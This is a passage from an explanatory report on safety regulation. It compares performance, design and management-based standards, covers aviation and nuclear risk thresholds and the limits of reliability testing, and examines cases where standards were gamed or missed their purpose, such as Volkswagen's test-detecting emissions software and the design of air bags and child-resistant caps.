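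Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe the same problem in nuclear power, where a rule may require an overall level of safety but also prescribe in detail how to model it. The operator has even less freedom if the regulator must approve its computer simulation. However, regulators can have good reasons to dictate the calculation. A common method makes results comparable and makes it harder for firms to fool themselves. The architect's sprinklers might also fail in a fire. A regulator who lets each firm choose its own model needs enough expertise to find the mistakes in all of them.

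A prescribed formula can still leave a company some choice in how to comply. American rules limit the pressure in a pipeline with a formula. Before safety factors, the limit is twice the strength of the steel times the thickness of the wall, divided by the pipe's diameter. A 20-inch pipe with quarter-inch walls and steel rated at 52,000 pounds per square inch has a limit of 1,300 pounds per square inch. With steel rated at 65,000, the walls can be a fifth of an inch thick for the same limit, so the company can use less of a stronger steel if that is cheaper. But it cannot raise the limit under this formula by watching the pipe more closely for cracks, because the formula has no term for monitoring.

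A very strict limit can also leave companies with only one way to meet it. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides from diesel engines by nearly 90%. Most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else available at the time could meet the limit, according to the National Academies. In the short term, the limit had the same effect as a rule requiring converters, but a manufacturer that later invented something better could use it without asking the agency to change the rule.

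### The cost argument

Economists favour performance standards mainly because companies can comply in whatever way costs them least. Suppose two firms have to reduce the same hazard to the same level, and two techniques would achieve this at the following invented costs:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique A** | 10 | 40 |
| **Technique B** | 30 | 12 |

The firms pay 50 in total if the regulator prescribes technique A and 42 if it prescribes B. Under a performance standard, firm 1 chooses A and firm 2 chooses B, so they pay 22. That is 28 less than if the regulator prescribed A, and the public is equally safe.

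But the regulator also has to check compliance. Checking whether a firm has installed technique A might cost 1, while measuring the firm's outcome might cost 16. Checking both firms would then cost 2 under the design standard and 32 under the performance standard, bringing the total costs to 52 and 54. The performance standard's saving of 28 disappears if measuring outcomes adds more than 28 to the cost of checking compliance.

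A regulator that knew all four figures in the table could prescribe A for firm 1 and B for firm 2, which would also cost the firms 22. The performance standard is useful because the regulator usually doesn't know these figures. Coglianese and Lazer assume that it generally costs firms less than the government to work out how to reach a goal, but that firms have little reason to share what they know. A performance standard lets firms use this knowledge without revealing it. If both firms had firm 1's costs, the regulator could prescribe A for both, and a performance standard would save nothing.

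The example also assumes that both techniques work. If B reduced the hazard only in firm 2's computer model, part of the saving would come from leaving the people living nearby exposed to the hazard. Design standards may therefore be better where a failure would be very serious and engineers already know a method that works well.

### Other advantages and costs

Supporters also expect performance standards to encourage new methods. A company that finds a cheaper way to meet a limit can use it immediately, whereas under a design standard it would first need an exemption or a new rule. Regulators also have less rewriting to do. For example, the steel casing of an offshore oil well has to sit in the middle of the hole so that the cement around it sets evenly. A 2016 American regulation requires adequate centring but not the usual spring-like device, so engineers can adopt a better one without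 waiting for an amendment. The limit itself may still need revision, particularly if the regulator based it on what was feasible at the time.

A performance standard also forces the regulator to decide what it wants to achieve. An agency can require railways to mow twice a year without asking how many fires this prevents. Some workshop participants called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" over this kind of uncertainty.

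A company gains nothing under an ordinary performance standard by doing better than the limit. A tax on each tonne of pollution gives it a reason to keep cutting pollution, as do permits it can sell if it pollutes less. These tools also let the companies that can cut pollution at the lowest cost make most of the reductions. But they depend even more on accurate measurement than a standard does, because every tonne affects what a company pays.

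Flexibility also has costs, because each firm has to find out which methods would work, and this may require engineers or consultants that a small company cannot afford. If each firm in the example had to spend 15 on this search, the total of 30 would exceed the saving of 28. Many small firms would rather be told exactly what to do. When the American pipeline regulator extended management-based rules to local gas networks, many of the hundreds of small utilities affected complained that they had too few engineers to analyse their own risks, and preferred prescriptive rules. The agency worked with small operators on a computer program, the Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan (SHRIMP), to help them comply.

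Governments and trade associations can also publish codes of practice, which describe one acceptable way to meet a performance standard. These codes are useful to small firms, and larger firms can in principle ignore them. But inspectors may come to treat the code as the rule, so a firm using another method has to justify it each time.

Regulators need different staff as well. The National Academies reported that the American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 installations. Each inspector could make roughly 160 inspections a year, over 20,000 in total, because they mostly worked through checklists of prescribed equipment. British and Norwegian regulators, which relied more on management-based rules, oversaw fewer than 500 installations but had relatively large staffs, including specialists in risk analysis. British officials spent days at a time on an installation,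 talking to workers and watching what they did. Performance standards can also require this kind of expertise if the regulator has to assess a company's predictions instead of reading a meter.

### When to use each type

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends mainly on how much it costs the regulator to measure outcomes and on how alike the firms are. Firms count as alike only if most of them work in similar ways and their technology is stable over time. The two conditions give four cases:

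| | Firms are alike | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes are cheap to measure** | Performance or design standard | Performance standard |
| **Outcomes are expensive to measure** | Design standard | Management-based regulation |

Food processing shows why a regulator might require each company to study its own production line. Inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which rarely reveals bacteria, and processors were adopting new methods faster than inspectors could keep up. A single prescribed technique would not have suited every plant, and checking the meat itself was difficult.

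Coglianese and Lazer present this as a general guide that applies when other things are equal. Good management might sometimes work better than any prescribed technology, even when the firms are alike. Management-based regulation may also fail where the other types fail. Companies may write plans that serve their own interests, or write good plans and neglect them. The regulator has trouble noticing either problem because it chose this type of rule where outcomes are hard to measure. This is a serious difficulty for AI laws that would require developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks.

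Regulators rarely have to choose just one type. American pipeline rules use all three to prevent the same danger, a ruptured pipe. Corrosion is a well-understood cause with a reliable remedy, so a design standard requires companies to run a low electric current through the pipe's steel. The pressure formula is a performance standard that addresses the risk of a pipe bursting. The risk of somebody digging into a pipe depends on what is nearby, so each company has to write its own plan for preventing such damage. Companies must also join a system that people call before they dig.

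A single rule can also combine types. US rules require passenger train carriages to be designed to crumple in a controlled way, and also set how much of the impact they must absorb. Other regulations prescribe a technique but let a firm use another if it shows that the result is at least as good. A small company can then follow the instructions, while a larger one can pay for the tests needed to justify something cheaper. This can become expensive for the regulator if many firms apply, because it has to assess every alternative.

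### How strong the evidence is

American governments have favoured performance standards for decades. In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to specify outcomes instead of methods wherever feasible. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other rules, after searching the academic literature and asking both the workshop's participants and an international mailing list on regulatory policy. Several participants thought performance standards were probably better in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged that they had little evidence for this.

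Cary Coglianese, a law professor who has long studied performance standards, has not become much more confident about their advantages. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), his summary of his own article in The Regulatory Review, describes their supposed superiority as "largely theoretical, even conjectural". Two years later, his *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the National Academies' findings to pipeline advisers, still reported a lack of systematic evidence about the advantages of any type of rule. This lack of evidence is no reason to prefer design standards, which researchers have not shown to be better either.

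Types of rules are difficult to compare well because a regulator usually applies the same rule to a whole industry, which leaves no similar firms under a different rule. The comparison is even harder when disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has a 1% chance of a disaster each year under one type of rule and a 0.5% chance under another. Fifty years without a disaster would be likely under either rule, with a chance of about 61% under the worse one and 78% under the better one.

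## How a risk threshold is chosen and checked

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on extremely rare accidents. The American limit for each type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems is one in a billion per hour of flight. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so nobody can check that it meets the limit by counting crashes before it enters service. Manufacturers have to calculate the risk instead, and regulators have to decide how far to trust the calculation.

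### One in a billion flight-hours

The binding American rule requires manufacturers to design an airliner's systems so that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from a single fault. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule gives no numerical probability. The FAA (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

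The number comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document without the force of law. It gives a maximum probability for each level of harm:

| Level | Typical effect of the failure | Highest chance per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | A small number of serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
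| **Catastrophic** | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These figures are approximate. For the two worst levels, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the guideline, because data on component failures are rarely precise. A manufacturer can also propose a different way of showing that it meets the rule. But a calculated chance of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

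In the 1960s, British regulators calculated how often each potentially catastrophic failure on Concorde could be allowed to happen. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight-hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight-hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. This gave each failure a limit of once in a billion flight-hours. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

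The guideline thus started from the accident rate that airlines had already achieved, not from a study of how much risk passengers would accept. It also limits each possible failure separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening in that fleet, which fits the legal definition, but 100 different possible failures, each at the limit, would together cause about six accidents. Modern airliners have fewer accidents than this, so most of their possible failures are presumably well below the limit.

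The standard a system must meet depends on how much harm the manufacturer expects its failure to cause. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had classed a malfunction of the software involved as no worse than "major" in normal flight, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of crew errors, so engineers and pilots have to judge whether a crew would cope.

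Industry has influenced the detailed rules more than the numerical risk threshold. Working groups of an FAA advisory committee spent years on the latest revision and finished their main recommendations in 2010, but the FAA did not issue the final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, until 2024. Almost all the organisations that commented on the draft asked the FAA to match European requirements more closely, so that manufacturers would not have to prove the same design safe in two ways. The FAA agreed to much of this.

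### A thousandth of other risks

In 1954 Congress told the American nuclear regulator to provide "adequate protection" and left it to decide what that meant. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a commercial reactor until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Before that, in 1973, the regulator's staff had proposed that a serious accident, defined as one exceeding certain radiation doses outside the plant, should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. In 1976 an expert advisory committee proposed the same number but defined a serious accident as one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

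After the accident at Three Mile Island, the committee drafted a fuller set of goals in 1980. It compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee would have allowed at most 10 delayed cancer deaths and aimed for fewer than two. It gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 100 people would count as about 251 deaths. Operators would have to make further improvements if these cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented.

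The NRC's final policy, issued in 1986, uses a simpler comparison. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people nearby already face of dying in other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year for an average person within a mile of the plant. The cancer goal allows about 2 in a million a year. The NRC had published trial goals in 1983 and evaluated them for two years. The final policy reduced the area over which the cancer risk is averaged from within 50 miles of the plant to within 10.

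The NRC held workshops and invited public comments on the goals. Many companies thought the figure should be 1% rather than 0.1%, allowing ten times the risk. No calculation could settle this disagreement. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr had estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. But people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. When Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), respondents wanted many existing risks to be lower. Taken literally, a goal tied to the risk of other accidents would also let nuclear plants become more dangerous if roads became more dangerous.

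The health goals are hard to check because the number of deaths depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. NRC staff therefore usually work with two frequencies that are easier to calculate. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years per reactor, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 years. Releases at that rate meet the goal for accidental deaths if each would kill fewer than 1 in 20 people living within a mile.

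The committee's 1980 draft had used the figure of 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the true frequency was much lower, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases after a meltdown, so that a plant would have to contain accidents as well as prevent them.

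None of these figures is a legal limit. The 1986 policy "was not a regulation", according to an NRC staff paper, though it influenced the guidelines the agency uses to decide whether improvements to existing plants are worth their cost. An operator that calculates a core-damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 has not broken the law by exceeding the goal. The NRC may look harder for improvements at that plant, and it can order changes regardless of cost if it finds the plant does not provide adequate protection.

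### The British duty to keep reducing risk

In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year, according to Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance cited by Koessler and colleagues. Between the two, the operator has a legal duty to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

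The approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, explain what risks it would tolerate. The agency published its answer in 1988, invited comments and revised it in 1992. The upper figure was close to the risk of dying on Britain's roads, where about 5,000 of the country's 57 million people died each year at the time, or roughly 1 in 11,000.

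Inspectors use the numbers as a guide. The binding duty to do what is reasonably practicable comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had interpreted similar words to mean that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A company accused of breaching the 1974 duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

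Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A better valve would halve this risk over the plant's remaining 40 years, preventing 0.2 deaths on average. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. If it costs £1 million, a company could refuse to install it under Judge Hand's test of negligence. But a British inspector who considered costs of up to three times the benefit proportionate would require it, even though the risk is already a tenth of the upper limit.

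The British system therefore gives companies less reason to stop improving once they reach a fixed number. It is also less predictable, because neither Parliament nor the courts have set how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to count as "grossly" disproportionate.

### When two safeguards fail together

To check a design against any of these thresholds, engineers usually break a rare accident into more common failures. Suppose a dangerous event, such as a tank overheating, starts 0.1 times a year. The plant has an automatic cut-off and a relief valve, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the expected rate of harm is:

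0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

This is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also has a 0.009 chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that both do so is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The rate of harm becomes:

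0.1 × (0.001 + 0.000081) = 0.000108 per year, or about 1.08 in 10,000 years.

The same plant now exceeds the limit, and shared failures account for more than 90% of the risk. A third safeguard would barely help if the same power cut disabled it too, because the rate would still be just above 1 in 10,000. Giving the relief valve its own power supply might help much more. If this halved the share of failures that affect both safeguards, the rate would fall to about 0.6 in 10,000.

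Engineers can easily underestimate this problem. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its flight controls. In 1989, fragments from an exploding engine cut the lines of all three on United Airlines Flight 232, and more than 110 people died in the crash landing. The FAA now lists other possible shared causes, including leaking fluids, local fires, maintenance mistakes and a sensor that feeds several systems. It treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. If losing both safeguards would be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that they fail independently before relying on the multiplication above.

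A safeguard can also break without anyone noticing. If a backup valve fails once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is at most about 1 in 1,000. The FAA accepts that figure as one way for a manufacturer to show that it has limited the danger. With a test every 10,000 hours, the chance would rise to about 1 in 100. Until 2024, FAA regulations let the agency certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers now have to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the likelihood of the rest.

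These calculations cover only accidents. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, and the NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 goals. A saboteur could disable both safeguards, so multiplying their failure rates would be a poor measure of the danger.

### What testing can show

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. At a rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test resembles real use.

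A test of 5,000 hours without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 per hour, which is 600,000 times the aviation guideline of one in a billion. To support the guideline figure, the engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. If a failure occurred and the engineers redesigned the system, they would strictly have to start again, because the earlier hours describe a different design.

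Even decades of operation may not be enough to show whether reactors meet a risk threshold. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one major core-melt accident, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be about 33%. The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's figure, but it is also compatible with a rate ten times as high.

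Engineers can estimate much lower failure rates by testing components than by testing the whole system. To show that a valve fails less than once in 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 valve-hours of testing, such as 300 valves running for 1,000 hours each. If failures were independent, two such valves would both fail in the same hour less than once in 10 billion hours. However, testing the valves separately does not show that their failures are independent.

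This method does not work for software. Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so a thousand computers running it may all fail on the same input. Testing every input is usually impossible too. A program with 64 on-off inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, and testing a million of them per second would take more than 500,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the alternatives. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers correct mistakes and project the trend forward, but they found that this would also take far too long at the low failure rates aircraft require. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the other versions can outvote one that fails. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail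 independently, but proving independence takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. When Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write versions of the same program without consulting one another, at least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more often than if the failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a failure-free record alone justifies only limited confidence in a program. If engineers know almost nothing else about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Evidence about the program's design and its developers' skill can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini did not think any available combination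 of evidence could justify claiming a failure risk as low as one in a billion.

Designers can make safety depend less on software. For example, the computerised system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor has a separate backup that does not use computers. The risk threshold for the whole plant can then be much stricter than the one the operator has to prove for the software.

### What regulators rely on instead

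For hardware, manufacturers combine component data with analysis of the design. In a fault tree, an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An engineer can also start with each component and work out what would happen if it broke. Both methods can reveal weaknesses, such as two pumps that depend on the same cable, even if the probability estimates are wrong, but neither can include a failure that nobody has thought of.

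Results can also vary greatly between analyses. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar nuclear plants in Tennessee have the same basic design and the same owner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, the owner originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. The recalculated likelihood was only twice as high. A revision of this size could move a plant from one side of a fixed threshold to the other. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system at plants designed by General Electric proved much less reliable in operation than estimated in the risk studies.

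For complex software and electronics, the FAA relies mainly on how manufacturers develop them. The industry standard it recognises, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. They include tracing each line of code to a requirement and having someone other than the programmer check the work. These practices probably remove many mistakes, but no study has shown that a program which meets all 71 objectives will fail less than once in a billion hours. In effect, inspectors check the practices in place of a failure limit that nobody can verify.

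Regulators also require protection that does not depend on getting the probabilities right. An older NRC paper describes three barriers around a reactor's radioactive material: sealed metal around the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system, and a containment building. Operating experience can also correct the original estimates. For example, if an aircraft system is too new for good data, the manufacturer can start with cautious assumptions and frequent checks, then check less often if the system proves reliable in service.

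### How much freedom companies have in practice

These regimes are only partly performance-based. Aircraft manufacturers have freedom over hardware design. Airbus, for example, used two hydraulic and two electrical systems to move the A380's flight controls, where earlier airliners typically had three hydraulic systems. But the ban on single faults restricts the design regardless of the calculated risk, and software developers mostly follow prescribed practices. The FAA does not apply the probability rule to escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their probability. It requires specific design features or reliability tests instead.

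American nuclear operators have less freedom, because most of their binding obligations are in detailed regulations and licences. Some of these are performance standards with narrow targets, such as the rule that the metal around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a loss of coolant. Until 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also prescribed much of the method for calculating that temperature. The agency uses its broader safety goals mainly to decide which requirements to add or relax.

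*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes the newer parts of American nuclear regulation as a mix of performance-based and management-based rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks measurable results such as unplanned shutdowns and releases of radioactive material. Its inspectors also spent about 5,000 hours a year at a typical plant with two reactors, checking how well the operator found and fixed problems. When the NRC began to focus inspections on the largest calculated risks, 60% of the staff who answered a survey expected safety margins to shrink. May also notes that security and emergency planning are especially hard to assess with probabilities.

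British operators have the most freedom on paper, since they propose their own safety measures and argue that nothing further is reasonably practicable. But inspectors normally expect them to start with established good practice and justify any departure from it. An operator with an unusual design can use a risk calculation to support its case, but is unlikely to persuade an inspector with that alone.

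## How performance standards are gamed or miss their purpose

Car exhaust is much easier to measure than the risk of a reactor accident, yet manufacturers of diesel engines have got around American emissions limits on a large scale at least twice. Coglianese identifies four dangers of performance standards. Companies and regulators may fight over the rule in court, companies may cheat, they may pass the required test in a way that defeats its purpose, or regulators may pursue one goal so narrowly that they harm another. In The Regulatory Review, he accepts that any type of rule can fail in these ways but thinks performance standards may make some failures more likely.

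### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides were about to become stricter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded that they could not meet the new limit with a car that enough people would buy. They decided to use software to recognise the official test and fully activate the emissions controls only during it.

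Recognising the test was fairly easy because the government had published it. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so anyone can work out how far the car should have travelled at each moment. The main American test covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that later versions of the engine software compared the car's progress with up to seven such schedules. The software assumed that a test was under way until the car had strayed from all seven, and only then weakened the emission controls. Mistakes would therefore usually leave the controls at full strength on the road rather than weaken them during a test. In 2014 the engineers also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers does not need to turn.

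The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The researchers had checked the cars for faults and tested them with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so the limit could be met in ordinary driving. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later linked the two worst results to Volkswagen.

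For 18 months after the study, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations. By the time the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company in September 2015, Volkswagen had been selling the cars for nearly seven years, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, advises agencies using performance standards to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. The Volkswagen case suggests that even a very large penalty may not deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. Volkswagen's main American settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion for some 590,000 cars, or roughly $34,000 per car. But if managers had put the chance of discovery at 5%, the expected penalty would have been only $1,700 per car.

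A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added screening for such software to its routine checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the kind of equipment that had exposed it. European officials had started preparing road tests before the scandal. Most of the organisations that supplied European data for ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars, belonged to the working group drafting those tests. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The road limit was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for less accurate equipment and more varied driving.

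Weak checking was mostly to blame, because the law already banned "defeat devices", meaning equipment or software that disables emissions controls in normal use. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with them since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen itself in 1973. A design standard requiring particular equipment would probably not have helped, because the two worst cars in the road tests already had devices for removing nitrogen oxides. One of these devices injected urea into the exhaust, and an inspector could have confirmed that the car had a urea tank without learning that the software was injecting too little urea.

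Inspectors could read the software instead, but this is hard because an expensive car may contain 100 million lines of code. Contag and colleagues found possible defeat devices in 406 of the 926 versions of engine software they analysed, relying partly on technical documents that car enthusiasts had circulated online. An agency could demand such documents from manufacturers, though it would still need people who could understand them.

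### Truck engines and disputes over the test

In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy truck engines had to meet an emissions limit averaged over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Their engines passed in the laboratory, but after a truck had been on the open road for some time, its computer allegedly changed the fuel settings to save fuel and improve the engine's response, even though this increased pollution. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the extra pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

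The manufacturers denied using defeat devices and settled with the government in 1998, agreeing to pay $83 million. Their defenders argued that the engines had met the EPA's standard on the EPA's own test. The book *Regulation by Litigation* accused the agency of using lawsuits to obtain reductions that its rules had failed to require. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replied that the agency was simply enforcing the law.

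The rules partly supported each side. The numerical limit applied to a laboratory test, while the ban on defeat devices was meant to limit pollution in actual driving. That ban is itself a loose standard. It covers features that make emission controls less effective in driving conditions a manufacturer could reasonably expect, but it has exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage, and lawyers can argue about whether a particular setting qualifies.

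The narrow test is more to blame here than in Volkswagen's case. The settlements added limits that applied across a broad range of speeds and loads, which left fewer conditions in which an engine could pollute freely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* also lets the EPA test heavy vehicles outside the standard conditions, in normal driving. A design standard that fixed the fuel settings would have prevented the switch, but would also have made it harder for manufacturers to develop engines that were both cleaner and more economical. In *The Law of the Test*, their longer study of the case, Coglianese and Nash warn that flexibility also encourages companies to innovate in ways that pass the test but frustrate the regulator's broader aim.

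Companies may also challenge a test before it takes effect. Around 1970, the American car-safety regulator decided to require cars to protect occupants in a crash without their having to fasten a seat belt. Chrysler and other manufacturers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the general plan but suspended the requirement because the regulator had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Two dummies that met the specification might give different results for the same car.

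A design standard would have avoided this dispute, though manufacturers could still have sued over its cost. How much conflict a rule causes also depends on how much the regulator demands. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) describe how the same regulator later took a more cooperative approach, which the industry accepted without suing, but they leave open whether this made driving much safer.

### Air bags

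The regulator's rule on automatic protection let manufacturers choose the method. By 1981 they planned to use automatic seat belts in about 99% of new cars, and passengers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The regulator withdrew the requirement because it was no longer confident that the rule would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned this decision, partly because the regulator had not considered requiring air bags. In 1991 Congress closed the gap in the performance standard with a design requirement that all new cars and light trucks have air bags by the late 1990s.

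The air bags themselves still had to pass a performance test, in which a car hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour carrying an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. To stop a person of that weight, the bag had to inflate with great force, which could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it. Between 1990 and 2008, inflating air bags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes in the United States, most of them unbelted or improperly restrained. Air bags saved many thousands of people over the same period.

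In 1997, regulators began allowing less forceful air bags. In 2000, they adopted tests with dummies representing infants, young children and small women as well as average men. Some manufacturers responded with sensors that switch the bag off when a child is in the seat.

More checking would not have prevented the deaths, because the air bags met the original test's requirements. The fault was in the test, which left out many of the people who would sit in the front seat. A design standard could have had the same fault if the regulator had prescribed an air bag its engineers had developed for an average man.

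### Child-resistant caps

American regulators began requiring child-resistant packaging for aspirin and other dangerous household products in the early 1970s. A manufacturer had to give its package to a panel of about 200 children under five, and at least 80% of them had to fail to open it. Adults also had to be able to open it, but the test used nobody over 45. Many older people, especially those with arthritis, struggled with the caps, so some left the bottle open. A visiting grandchild could then reach the pills more easily than before.

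The economist W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1984 that the rules had led to about 3,500 additional child poisonings a year from painkillers, partly because parents became less careful. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, found in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had reduced children's deaths from prescription medicines by up to 45%. The two studies covered different products and outcomes, and both relied on estimates of what would have happened without the rules. Rodgers's result suggests that the caps prevented many deaths even though some bottles were left open.

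In 1995 the Commission changed the main adult panel to people aged 50 to 70. Manufacturers then developed caps that depended less on strength. Stricter inspection would not have helped because, as with air bags, the original test had overlooked some of the people who would use the product. Under the performance standard, the Commission only had to change the test. A design standard might well have prolonged the problem, because the Commission would have had to find a better cap itself before replacing the old one.

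### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1991 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code. A review had found the old system inefficient and too restrictive for builders with cheaper methods. The new code required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause damage, and the main structure to last at least 50 years. Nobody could measure this when a building was finished, so whoever approved it had to predict how it would perform.

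A developer could ask either the local council or a private certifier to check a design, and the council had to accept a private certificate. The law did not require inspections during construction. May describes how developers could choose both a lenient council area and a lenient certifier, which led to a "race to the bottom", much as companies can look for lenient verifiers in other industries. Some councils also avoided strict checks to attract development. A new national agency, the Building Industry Authority, was supposed to supervise the certifiers, but many certifiers were poorly trained, and the agency gave them little guidance on judging new materials.

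From the mid-1990s, water began leaking into houses and flats in New Zealand, particularly those with smooth, plaster-like outer walls. Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes were affected. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the number at between 22,000 and 89,000, most likely 42,000, and the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) cites a number of homes close to the upper end of PricewaterhouseCoopers' range.

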